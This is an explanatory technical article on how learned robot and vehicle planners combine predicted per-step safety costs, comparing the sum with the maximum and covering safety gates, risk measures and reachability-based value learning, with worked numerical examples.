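# Maximum or Sum: How Learned Planners Combine Predicted Safety Costs

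## How a learned planner predicts and scores danger

A learned planner chooses its actions by predicting their consequences with a model trained on data. Engineers use such planners to control robot arms, walking machines and simulated vehicles. Before it acts, the planner compares several candidate plans, each a sequence of actions over a fixed number of future steps called the planning horizon (H). For every step of every plan, it predicts a safety cost, a number that is larger when the step is more dangerous. A ten-step plan therefore has ten costs, which the planner must combine into one number before it can compare the plan with other plans or with a limit.

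The aggregation rule combines a plan's predicted safety costs into one score. The two simplest rules are to add the costs up and to keep only the largest. These two rules can rank the same two plans in opposite order. Some published planners use the sum and others use the maximum.

### The planning loop

The predictions come from a world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a model that builds an internal state from the history of observations and actions, then uses that state and a proposed action to predict the next state, the reward (a measure of progress on the task) and the safety cost. The planner in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) has typical parts: an encoder that compresses the current state of the environment into a vector called the latent state, a dynamics network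 that predicts the next latent state, and two networks that estimate the reward and the cost at each step.

For each decision, the encoder turns the current observation, often a camera image, into a latent state. The planner then samples a batch of candidate plans and simulates each one in a rollout, in which the dynamics network predicts H steps ahead, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. Each rollout also produces a predicted reward and a predicted cost for every step. The planner scores the plans, executes the beginning of the best one, observes the result and starts again.

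Planners differ in how much of a plan they execute before replanning. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) executes only the first action, while the planner in *Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) executes 10 to 25 steps, depending on the task. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) explains that planners discard the rest because a new search corrects for the model's prediction errors and takes in feedback from the environment. So a planner that looks ten steps ahead but executes one action at a time judges each plan partly on nine actions that it will reconsider before taking.

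The rollout takes the most compute, so Deng and colleagues tested whether a network could judge danger without it, from only the current image and the proposed actions. They measured how often a risk network of fixed size ranks a dangerous plan above a safe one when both start from the same observation, so chance is 0.5. A network that received only the current state scored exactly 0.500 because its input was the same for every plan compared. Adding the actions raised the score to 0.547 on a two-room navigation task and 0.527 on a jointed arm. When the network received the predicted future states, it scored 0.791 on both tasks.

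Many planners search for good plans with the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of action sequences from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, scores them by rollout and keeps the few that score best. It then shifts the centre and spread of the distribution to match those plans and draws again. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), the planner draws 300 plans a round, keeps 10 and repeats this for 15 rounds, for a total of 4,500 imagined futures per decision. Deng and colleagues use three rounds of 128. As *Bilinear World Models* (2026) points out, the method treats the world model as a black box. It needs no derivatives of the prediction, so it works without difficulty on a scoring rule with sharp corners, such as a maximum.

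Many planners of this kind have no safety cost. The pseudocode in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), for instance, scores a plan by the squared distance between its last predicted state and the goal, so nothing that happens on the way affects the score. Deng and colleagues found that, on the jointed-arm task, a search that scored only the predicted end point reached the goal in 81.17% of runs, but reached it without breaking a safety rule in only 9.50%.

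### What the cost measures

Safety costs come in several forms, and the form limits what an aggregation can do with them. The simplest is a binary cost, which is 1 if the step breaks a rule and 0 if it does not. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe-learning methods, in which a robot incurs a binary cost when it exceeds a speed limit, leaves the permitted region or touches the ground with a restricted limb. Binary costs are easy to record, and the planner in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) learns to avoid violations from them alone. A network that learns to predict a binary cost usually outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the predicted cost can be a fraction even though the true cost is always 0 or 1.

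A graded cost grows with the severity of the violation. Two of the CRAX costs are graded. One rises as the robot moves deeper into a hazard region, and the other rises as it climbs further above a height limit. Both are zero as long as the robot obeys the rule, even if only barely.

A signed safety margin also measures how far a safe state is from failure. According to *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), experts typically design it as a distance to the set of failure states, with negative values inside that set. A robot that clears a wall by two centimetres and one that clears it by two metres both have a binary cost of 0, but their margins differ. Deng and colleagues use binary violation labels for navigation and the jointed arm, and signed clearances for tasks in which the robot has to push or grasp objects.

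With margins, lower numbers mean more danger, so the worst moment of a plan is the one with the smallest margin. *When World Models Lie* (2026) defines a state's value in terms of the lowest margin on the trajectory that follows. If a planner added up raw margins, a metre of clearance at one step would cancel a collision at another. To use a sum, it must first convert each margin into a cost that is never negative, for example by counting only the depth of penetration.

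### Limits, penalties and gates

Most work on safe reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error under safety limits) starts from the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d. The agent should find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d. Tomilin and colleagues call this limit on expected total cost the most widely adopted formulation in the field.

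In the CRAX experiments, a policy counts as safe if its total cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. With a binary cost, a robot can break its rule about two dozen times in every episode and still count as safe.

That is plainly the wrong test for some harms. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhao, He and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A single early release violates this constraint, whatever the robot does before or after. They study state-wise constraints, which the cost must satisfy at every step. One way to impose such a constraint is to limit the maximum cost along a trajectory, which *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as a widely used approach.

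Apart from the choice of aggregation, a designer has to decide what the aggregated cost does to a plan. One option is a penalty in the score:

score = predicted reward − λ × aggregated cost

Here λ is a weight that sets how much predicted cost lowers a plan's score. Under a penalty, a plan with enough reward can be chosen however high its cost. The other option is a safety gate, which rejects every plan whose aggregated cost exceeds a threshold and ranks the rest by reward. Latyshev and colleagues describe a gate on the discounted sum of predicted costs. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) also gates on summed cost and in one version adds a penalty.

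A gate needs a rule for when too few plans pass. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a version of the cross-entropy method that first collects the plans whose predicted cost is within the limit. If there are enough of them to fill the elite, it keeps those with the highest reward. Otherwise, it ignores reward for that round and keeps the plans with the lowest predicted cost from the whole batch, which shifts the next batch towards safer plans.

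A planner can use both a penalty and a gate, and aggregate risk differently in each. In the planner of Deng and colleagues, a trained policy first proposes a plan, and the world model predicts a risk for each block of five actions. If the largest of these risks is within the threshold, the robot executes the plan unchanged. Otherwise, the planner searches for alternatives, giving each plan a smooth penalty for its average risk over the blocks. The final choice uses the maximum again, so only plans with every block within the threshold are eligible, and the planner takes the one closest to the original proposal. If none is eligible, the robot either stands still or takes a plan with the lowest smoothed risk. The average can guide the search even when every plan in the batch fails, which a pass-or-fail test cannot do.

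### The sum and the maximum

Write c(1), c(2), …, c(H) for the predicted cost sequence of one plan. The aggregations are then:

- sum: c(1) + c(2) + … + c(H)
- discounted sum: c(1) + γc(2) + γ²c(3) + … + γᴴ⁻¹c(H), where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later costs count for less
- maximum: the largest of c(1), …, c(H)

If no cost is negative and there is no discounting, the sum and the maximum constrain each other:

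maximum ≤ sum ≤ H × maximum

The left half holds because the largest cost is one of the terms in the sum, and the other terms cannot lower the total. The right half holds because replacing each of the H costs with the largest one cannot lower the total either, and the new total is H times the maximum.

A limit on either the maximum or the sum therefore implies some limit on the other, though often a useless one. Suppose a designer wants no step of a ten-step plan to cost more than 0.3 but can limit only the sum. The sum must then stay at or below 0.3, which allows an average of only 0.03 per step and rules out many harmless plans. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* that, when costs are discounted, a policy that respects a limit at every step also respects a suitably chosen cumulative limit, but the reverse need not hold.

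Two invented ten-step plans show how the maximum and the sum disagree. The steady plan has a predicted safety cost of 0.2 at every step. The spike plan has a predicted safety cost of 0 at nine steps and 0.9 at the other.

| Aggregation | Steady plan | Spike plan | Plan with the lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 0.9 | Spike |
| Discounted sum (γ = 0.9), spike at step 1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | Spike |
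| Discounted sum (γ = 0.9), spike at step 10 | 1.30 | 0.35 | Spike |
| Maximum | 0.2 | 0.9 | Steady |

If the two plans have the same predicted reward, a planner that sums costs picks the spike plan, and a planner that takes the maximum picks the steady one. The plans sit at the two ends of the inequality because the sum is ten times the maximum for the steady plan and equal to the maximum for the spike plan.

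The discounted rows show why the inequality needs undiscounted costs. A spike of 0.9 at the last step adds only 0.35 to the discounted total. The later the spike comes, the less it adds, whereas the maximum is 0.9 wherever the spike falls.

Neither rule is inherently stricter, because strictness also depends on the threshold. A gate that limits the sum to 1.0 admits the spike plan and rejects the steady one, while a gate that limits the maximum to 0.5 does the opposite. Both plans fail if the limit on the sum is lowered to 0.5, and both pass if the limit on the maximum is raised to 0.95. The maximum is even cruder when costs are truly binary, because it is 1 whether a plan has one violation or ten, while the sum equals the number of violations.

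### Two senses of "risk-averse"

Risk aversion is strictly an attitude to uncertain outcomes, so keeping the maximum does not by itself make a planner risk-averse. A risk-averse investor prefers a certain return to a gamble with a higher average return. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) places robots on the same scale, according to how they weigh the different ways the future might turn out. A robot that judges an action by its expected cost is risk-neutral, and one that judges it by the worst possible outcome is extremely risk-averse.

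A maximum over time compares different moments within one future. It needs no probabilities, so a planner can compute it from a single deterministic prediction. The spike plan above, for example, has no uncertainty, and its maximum is 0.9.

How a planner combines costs over time is independent of how it summarizes them across possible outcomes. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) describes a planner that cannot observe its true state, so it keeps a probability distribution over possible states. At each step it calculates the average cost over the worst fraction of those states, called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and it adds these values up over time. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues do the reverse. They limit the *expected* maximum cost of a trajectory, which means taking the cost at the worst moment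 of each possible trajectory and averaging over the trajectories.

When costs are uncertain, it matters whether a planner averages over possible futures before or after taking the maximum. Suppose the spike of 0.9 is certain to come but is equally likely to fall on any of the ten steps. The expected cost of each step is then 0.09. A planner that averages first and then takes the maximum gets 0.09, which greatly understates the danger. If it takes the maximum within each possible future and then averages, it gets 0.9. A sum gives 0.9 in either order.

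## The case for limiting the worst predicted moment

The case for limiting the maximum predicted cost rests on harms that happen at a single moment and are permanent, such as a robot dropping and breaking a glass. If a ten-step plan contains a collision at step 4, the plan is unacceptable even if the other nine steps are safe.

In their survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and colleagues point out that a rule against collisions depends only on the current state of the system, regardless of how well the car drove before. A limit on a running total also takes past driving into account. A car with a clean record for the past minute has more of its cost budget left than one that has brushed several kerbs, so the limit allows the first car a worse next moment, although a collision would do the same damage in either case.

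Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that one large violation can be catastrophic no matter how small the total cost is. They consider a trajectory with low costs at most steps and one severe violation far more dangerous than one whose costs stay within a bound throughout. By this reasoning, the steady plan is the safer of the two ten-step plans above, and the sum ranks them in the wrong order.

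A limit on the sum can also rule out predicted collisions if the designer gives a collision a cost larger than the whole limit. If no cost is negative, the other steps cannot lower the total, so every plan with a predicted collision is rejected. This works for harms that the designer has foreseen and assigned a cost. But the limit also rejects plans whose many small costs add up to more than it allows, so it cannot express a rule that caps the cost of each step but allows any number of steps just below the cap.

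Using the maximum cost keeps safe moments from offsetting a dangerous one, but a high enough reward can still offset it if the planner only subtracts that maximum from the reward. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* gives the example of a self-driving car, which should never get too close to a pedestrian to save travel time. With only a subtracted penalty, the planner would still choose the close pass if it saved enough time. The argument from irreversible harm therefore supports using the maximum as a safety gate much more strongly than using it as a penalty.

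Mukhopadhyay and colleagues add a technical reason for caution about penalties. In an ordinary CMDP, under mild conditions, training with a suitably weighted penalty instead of a limit on total cost can still reach the best reward that the limit allows. They show that this property, called a zero duality gap, can fail when the limit applies to the maximum, even in a problem with only two states. Expected total cost is a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, but the maximum along a trajectory has no such simple form. A training method that only adjusts the penalty's weight may therefore miss the best safe policy.

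### One threshold for every step

Suppose a designer will accept a cost of at most w at any step. A plan meets this limit exactly when its maximum cost is at most w. No step's cost exceeds the maximum, so if the maximum is at most w, every step's cost is too. The maximum is also the cost of some step, so if every step's cost is at most w, the maximum is too. This holds for any number of steps and for costs of any scale or sign.

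This equivalence lets one limit replace many. That saves a lot of computation during training, because every possible transition between states would otherwise need its own constraint. According to *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, the computation would grow almost with the cube of the horizon. A planner that has already predicted ten costs could check each one with almost no extra computation and get the same answer as from checking the maximum.

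If w is above zero and the plan has H steps, with H at least two, no limit on the sum can accept exactly the plans in which every step costs at most w. With ten steps and an accepted level of 0.3, the limit must be at least 3.0 to admit a plan that costs 0.3 at every step. The spike plan, with a total of 0.9, then passes, although its worst step costs three times the accepted level. The same happens for any such w and H, because a single cost just above w, with zeros elsewhere, gives a smaller total than H costs of exactly w.

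The equivalence holds for a single trajectory but not for an average over trajectories. With binary costs, a limit of 0.1 on the *expected* maximum lets a policy violate the rule in one trajectory out of ten. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* objects to limits in expectation for this reason, and proposes limiting the average maximum plus a multiple of its variance, so that only a small share of trajectories can exceed the threshold. A planner that makes a single deterministic prediction for each plan avoids the averaging, but its guarantee covers only what the world model predicts, so a plan whose predicted maximum is well under the threshold can still end in a collision the model missed.

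### How safe steps cancel a violation

The sum fails more badly when costs can be negative. This happens when an engineer defines cost as the safety margin with its sign reversed, so that a robot two metres from a wall has a cost of −2 and a robot five centimetres inside the wall has a cost of 0.05. If a ten-step plan keeps two metres of clearance for nine steps and puts the robot five centimetres into the wall on the other step, its costs add up to −17.95, far below any sensible limit. The plan's maximum cost is 0.05, so a threshold of zero on the maximum would reject it.

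Each further step in open space lowers the sum by 2. A planner that limits the sum could therefore wait in open space first and then have a deeper collision without exceeding the limit.

Setting negative costs to zero before adding keeps them from canceling positive ones, but it also removes the difference between a near miss and a pass with plenty of room. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026), which presents a method for scoring completed drives, criticizes binary collision labels for losing the same distinction. With the maximum, a designer can keep the signed values, reject plans whose maximum is above zero, and prefer the plan with the most room to spare among those that remain.

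### What happens when the plan gets longer

A plan with a predicted cost of 0.2 at every step has a sum of 2.0 over ten steps and 5.0 over twenty-five, but its maximum is 0.2 in both cases. If the designer lengthens the horizon, a threshold on the maximum keeps its meaning, while a threshold on the sum needs a new value. The same is true if the planner predicts in finer time steps, because halving the step length roughly doubles the number of costs in the sum. A threshold on the maximum is also in the same units as the cost at each step, such as millimetres if the cost is penetration depth.

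Dividing the sum by the number of steps would keep it from growing merely because a plan is longer, but one dangerous step would then count for less in a longer plan. A single cost of 0.9 adds 0.09 to the average of a ten-step plan but only 0.036 to that of a twenty-five-step plan.

Total cost mixes danger with duration, as Zhao and colleagues found when they tested *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, a training method that limits the maximum cost. Their simulated humanoid had a lower cost per step with this method than with any other they compared, but a higher total cost per episode than with several of them. It took more cautious routes around the hazards, which made its episodes longer.

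The maximum still depends on the horizon, because an added step can raise it but never lower it. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a network to predict whether a four-legged robot would get through the next H steps without a failure. Longer horizons caught more of the failures that build up slowly, but they were harder to learn and could make the robot overly cautious in unfamiliar conditions. So although repeating the same predicted cost does not raise the maximum, a longer horizon adds steps at which a higher cost might be predicted, whether because of real danger or a prediction error.

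### When both rules admit the same plans

If no cost is negative and the threshold is zero, the sum and the maximum admit the same plans, because each is zero only when every cost is zero. Discounting does not change this if γ is above zero. A designer who has exact binary costs and tolerates no violation can therefore use either rule to accept or reject plans.

A limit of zero on the total cost allows the same policies as a limit of zero on the maximum. Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero for every safe-learning method they compared, so the lower costs they report for their own method must come from how it learns. This weakens some of the evidence that seems to favour the maximum.

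The two rules can disagree when the threshold is positive, when costs can be negative, or when the planner uses the costs to rank plans. Ranking matters even with a threshold of zero, because sometimes no plan passes and the planner has to pick the least bad one. The two rules might then pick different plans, as they do with the spike plan and the steady plan.

In a learned planner, the zero-threshold case is mostly theoretical. A network that predicts the probability of a violation typically gives a small positive number even for a safe step, so a threshold of zero would reject almost every plan. The designer therefore has to choose a positive threshold, and the choice between maximum and sum then affects which plans pass. Suppose one plan has twenty-five harmless steps, each predicted at 0.02, and another has one step at 0.5 and twenty-four at zero. Both sums are 0.5, but the maxima are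 0.02 and 0.5, so only a limit on the maximum can separate the two plans.

### How Risk-Triggered Search uses the maximum

Deng and colleagues built Risk-Triggered Search around an existing controller that turns the current camera image and an image of the goal directly into a plan, which they call the nominal plan. They leave the controller and its world model unchanged and add a risk head, a small network that scores danger. On four of their five tasks, the planner checks 25 steps ahead, in five blocks of five actions.

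For each block, the world model predicts the latent state in which the block would begin. The risk head turns that state and the block's actions into a risk score. On a maze task with unfamiliar layouts, it also receives a small map of the obstacles around the predicted position. The planner subtracts a threshold from the score, so a positive result is an alarm:

block score = predicted risk − threshold

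The training labels come from a simulator and mark whether a violation occurred. Deng and colleagues train the risk head on the world model's predicted states, rather than on encodings of the true future images, so that the head learns to handle the prediction errors that occur in use.

The robot executes the nominal plan unless one of the plan's five blocks triggers an alarm, which starts a search. The search uses the cross-entropy method, which samples 128 plans in each of three rounds and keeps the best eight each time. It then evaluates the mean of the last distribution, for a total of 385 evaluations. Candidates are eligible only if they pass the same test as the nominal plan. Because a limit on the maximum applies to every block, one alarm excludes a plan regardless of the other four blocks.

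The planner takes the eligible plan closest to the nominal plan. Measuring closeness by ordinary squared distance would often make the robot stop. Suppose the nominal action points straight into a wall with length v. Stopping changes the action by v², while sliding along the wall with length s changes it by v² + s², so stopping is always the smaller change. Deng and colleagues add a second term, the squared difference between the lengths of the two actions. The total is then 2v² for stopping and v² + s² + (s − v)² for sliding. The sliding total is smallest at s = v/2, where it equals 1.5v², so the robot slides along the wall at half the nominal speed.

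Deng and colleagues prove that when the trigger and the gate use the same test, skipping the search never changes what the robot does if the nominal plan doesn't set off the trigger. If the search had run, the nominal plan would have been among the candidates and passed the gate. The search would then have chosen it, because its distance from itself is zero, less than that of any other plan. In 1,968 pairs of simulated runs, with and without skipping, the actions were identical. A limit on summed risk would give the same guarantee if the planner used it for both the trigger and the gate, so this result doesn't favor the maximum over the sum.

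### Why the search follows an average

During the search itself, the planner ranks plans by their distance from the nominal plan plus an average of smoothed block scores. The smoothing function is

softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

which is close to zero when x is strongly negative and close to x when x is large. It is always positive, so a safe block cannot cancel a dangerous one as it could in a plain average of signed scores.

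Three invented plans show the strengths and limits of each measure. The scores already have the threshold subtracted, so a plan passes the gate if its largest score is at most zero.

| Plan | Block scores | Maximum | Plain average | Average after softplus | Passes the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1.5, −1, −1, −1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.95 | No |
| B | 2, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2 | −0.40 | 0.68 | No |
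| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.69 | Yes |

Plan B is plan A with one of its two dangerous blocks repaired. The worst block is the same in both plans, so both have a maximum of 2, and a search that ranked plans by their maximum would rank them equally. The smoothed average falls from 0.95 to 0.68, so a search that uses it keeps plan B and can work on the remaining block in the next round.

When one predicted cost is larger than all the others, a small change to any other cost leaves the maximum unchanged. The derivative of the maximum is 1 with respect to the largest cost and 0 with respect to the rest, so a planner that follows gradients gets information from only one step. The cross-entropy method doesn't need gradients, but it does need plans to have different scores, and different plans often have the same maximum.

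The average would be a poor way to choose the final plan. Plan B has a slightly lower smoothed risk than plan C, although B contains an alarm and C does not. The plain average is even worse, because it puts plan B well below zero. Recovery-MPC, a planner that Deng and colleagues adapted for comparison, uses the same maximum to trigger its search but then picks the plan with the lowest summed risk, even if some of that plan's blocks are still above the threshold.

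Deng and colleagues explain that they use the smoothed risk to guide exploration, and the hard gate and the distance to make the final choice, to guarantee that a safe nominal plan is always selected. The sparse signal from a maximum is another reason for this design, but their experiments do not measure how much it matters. In their main ablation of the search, they changed the distance measure and kept the averaged risk throughout.

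*Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) describes a planner for robots moving among pedestrians. The planner gives each step a penalty proportional to its collision probability, plus an extra penalty if that probability is above a threshold. If the robot starts in a spot that is already too risky, the planner still returns a plan, one that keeps down both the collision probability and the number of steps above the threshold. If the first step is the worst in every candidate plan, all the candidates have the same maximum, so a search guided by the maximum cannot single out the plan that leaves the danger zone soonest.

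The sparse signal also makes maximum costs harder to learn. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to predict how much further the maximum would rise during the rest of an episode. Once the worst moment has passed, the correct answer is zero for every later step, so zeros dominated the training data. They discarded enough zeros to match the number of non-zero examples. On a simulated drone, this raised the reward and brought the cost closer to zero. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a study of safety for humanoid robots, reports the related problem that training updates that look only one step ahead are inefficient at passing a warning back from a danger many steps away.

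### Worst cases in other recent planners

Few learned planners from 2025 and 2026 appear to use a hard gate on the maximum predicted cost over time. Researchers in robotics and driving often share the concern about the worst moment but build it into their systems in other ways.

Ju and colleagues label a training state unsafe if any failure occurs within the next H steps, which amounts to taking the maximum of a binary failure cost. They look several steps ahead because a walking robot seldom fails all at once. A slight scuff of the foot may break no rule but leave the robot unable to recover a few steps later, and checking only the next step would miss this. They use the prediction to correct a trained policy's action and do not compare candidate plans.

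In motion planning, the counterpart of the maximum cost is the minimum clearance. *Terminal Matters* (2026) defines a trajectory's obstacle clearance as the minimum distance from obstacles over all its states. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) evaluates driving with a similar quantity, the minimum time to collision, as a measure of extreme risk. It also reports the average time to collision as a measure of risk over the whole interaction. Neither measure determines which plan the car executes.

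The driving planner in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) predicts the future for each candidate trajectory and multiplies the credit for progress and comfort by a safety factor between 0 and 1. A predicted collision lowers the factor, so a smooth and fast journey cannot simply outweigh a crash, as it could if the planner added the terms. But early collisions lower the factor more than late ones, whereas a maximum treats a collision the same whenever it happens.

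Other planners take the worst case over something other than time. *CorrRisk-WM* (2026) adds up the predicted risk from each nearby road user over the horizon, then keeps only the highest total. This prevents twenty distant cars from masking the risk to one pedestrian in serious danger, but summing over time can still mask a brief spike in that pedestrian's risk.

*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) takes the worst case over possible traffic futures. Its planner uses the most costly future for the first second and probability-weighted costs after that. The stated reason is that a pure average can give too little weight to unlikely futures with high costs. On the nuScenes driving data, this mixture gave an average collision rate of 0.07%, against 0.17% for probability weighting throughout. Extending the worst case to the full three seconds raised the rate to 0.19%, slightly above the rate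 for probability weighting alone. The experiment does not test a maximum over time, but it is evidence against assuming that a more pessimistic aggregation is always safer.

Some researchers choose the sum for safety reasons. *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026) ranks a car's candidate paths by safety first and uses progress only to break ties, yet it sums the safety scores of all steps. The stated reason is that long exposure to risk should count as well as brief violations, and a maximum does not reflect how long the exposure lasts.

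Other work also supports a hard gate, though not specifically one on the maximum. The robot planner in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) ranks plans with a learned score but never executes one that its separate safety shield rejects, however good the score or confident the model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* likewise recommends setting explicit safety margins and rejecting unsafe candidate plans outright. It also recommends that researchers report what a planner does when no candidate passes, because a system can look safe merely by stopping often. This matters especially for a gate on the maximum, because it rejects every candidate if each contains even one bad step.

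## How a maximum is learned beyond the planning horizon

A gate on the maximum checks only the steps that the planner predicts, so it can pass a plan that leads to a violation after the horizon. Suppose a car is speeding toward a wall and will hit it at step 14, but its planner looks only ten steps ahead. All ten predicted costs may be low even though the car is already too close to stop, so the plan passes. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) explains that real-time limits on computation usually keep the horizon much shorter than the task.

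A car can reach a state where it has broken no rule yet but no choice of actions can prevent a violation. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "largest feasible set" for the states from which at least one policy can stay safe forever. A plan that ends outside this set leads to a violation whatever the planner does next.

To reject such plans, the planner must estimate the worst cost after the last predicted state. A network can learn to predict future costs from data, but the usual training method assumes that costs add up, so it learns their total instead of their maximum. One remedy is to use a training rule that works with a maximum, and another is to rewrite the maximum as a sum.

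### A recursion for the worst cost

Write c(s) for the cost of state s, s′ for the state that follows it, and V(s) for the value of s, which is the number the network learns to predict. If the value is a discounted total cost, it satisfies

V(s) = c(s) + γV(s′)

The total cost from a state s is the present cost plus the discounted total from the next state, s′. A network can therefore learn from single steps, before a trajectory ends. In this method, called temporal-difference learning, each update moves the network's estimate for s towards the observed cost plus its discounted estimate for s′.

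A maximum splits in the same way. The largest cost in a sequence is either the first one or the largest of the rest, so under a fixed policy

V(s) = max{c(s), V(s′)}

If the robot can choose its actions, each action leads to a different next state. The worst cost after an action is the larger of c(s) and the value of the state it leads to, and the best action makes this as small as possible. The present cost is the same whichever action the robot takes, so only the second term depends on the choice:

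V(s) = max{c(s), min over actions of V(s′)}

Some course of action keeps every future cost within the accepted level if and only if V(s) is at most that level.

This recursion comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which a system can avoid failure. Some versions also allow for disturbances. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one in which the system chooses the best actions against the worst disturbance. Many papers in this field use safety margins instead of costs, which swaps the minimum and the maximum but changes nothing else.

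### Why learning needs a discount

The recursion is correct, but it can have more than one solution. Suppose a robot has parked in a spot with a cost of 0 and will stay there. The next state is the same as the present one, so V = max{0, V}. The true value, 0, satisfies this equation, but so do 0.4 and 7. If the network starts with an estimate of 0.4, every update returns 0.4, and the network keeps overestimating the cost.

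The mathematical reason is that the update is not a contraction. A contraction shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at least a fixed factor each time, so repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting point. The update for a discounted sum is a contraction because it multiplies the next state's estimate by γ.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, showed that a discount can do the same for reachability. For a fixed policy, *λ-Reachability* gives their equation as

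V(s) = (1 − γ)c(s) + γ max{c(s), V(s′)}

For the parked robot, this becomes V = γ max{0, V}, and the only solution is 0. In general, changing the estimate of V(s′) changes the maximum by at most the same amount, and multiplying by γ shrinks that change. One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. If the episode ends now, the maximum is the present cost; if it continues, the maximum also includes later costs. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true maximum.

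Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against analytic and numerical solutions. Exact reachability calculations become impractical as the number of state variables grows, but their method learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 variables.

The discount has a drawback, as an example shows. A robot passes through states with costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3, then stays in the fourth.

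| State | Cost | Exact value | Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.757 | 0.885 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.830 | 0.893 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

The calculation runs backwards from state 4, which has a value of 0.3 because the cost never changes again. State 3 has a value of 0.9, its own cost. The exact recursion also gives states 2 and 1 a value of 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the value of state 2 is instead 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83, and that of state 1 is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.757. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would wrongly admit state 1.

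The discounted value is therefore closer to a discounted sum than a true maximum is. For the earlier spike plan, with 0.9 at the tenth step and zeros elsewhere, the discounted reachability value at the first step is 0.9 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.35, which equals the plan's discounted sum.

Signed costs make the problem worse, because a large clearance now can outweigh a shallow collision later. Suppose a robot is one metre from a wall and will be five centimetres inside it at the next step, so its costs are −1 and then 0.05. With γ = 0.9, the value of its current state is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.055. This is below the threshold of zero, so the gate accepts the state one step before the collision. With γ = 0.99, the value is 0.0395 and the gate rejects the state. A γ close to 1 gives earlier warnings, but each update then removes less of the error in the estimates.

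Researchers are still working on this trade-off. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes some recent discounted formulations for obtaining a contraction by changing what reachability means. It proposes an update meant to preserve the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and reports close agreement with Hamilton-Jacobi solutions in numerical experiments.

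### Joining the rollout to the learned value

A planner can combine its predicted costs with the value of the last state it predicts:

plan cost = max{c(1), c(2), …, c(H), V(last predicted state)}

This is the recursion for the maximum, written out for H steps. If the planner in the four-step example predicts only states 1 and 2, its rollout maximum is 0.2. The exact value of state 2 is 0.9, so the combined maximum is 0.9, and the planner rejects the plan at a threshold of 0.5. The value of state 2 includes that state's own cost, which the planner has already counted, but counting a cost twice doesn't change a maximum as it would a sum.

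The learned value depends on whether it assumes a fixed policy or the best available actions. Suppose the robot could turn at state 2 and stop in a place with a cost of 0.4. The best achievable value of state 2 is then max{0.2, min(0.9, 0.4)} = 0.4, and the plan passes. Using this value is reasonable if the planner will find the turn when the robot reaches state 2. If the robot will keep going straight, the correct value is the fixed policy's, 0.9.

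The discount distorts only the part of the estimate beyond the horizon. With γ = 0.9, the two-step rollout gives 0.83, while the learned value of state 1 alone is 0.757. A three-step rollout would give the exact maximum, 0.9, if the world model predicts the third state correctly.

Limiting the combined maximum is equivalent to limiting every predicted cost and the terminal value, so the planner can check them separately. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that does this. It uses obstacle geometry to keep each predicted position clear of obstacles, and applies a learned reachability constraint only to the last state. Applying the learned constraint at every step would make the number of network evaluations grow with the horizon. The extra checks would add no safety if the learned set of safe states were exact and the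 obstacles did not change, but with an approximate set, the terminal check alone may not be enough.

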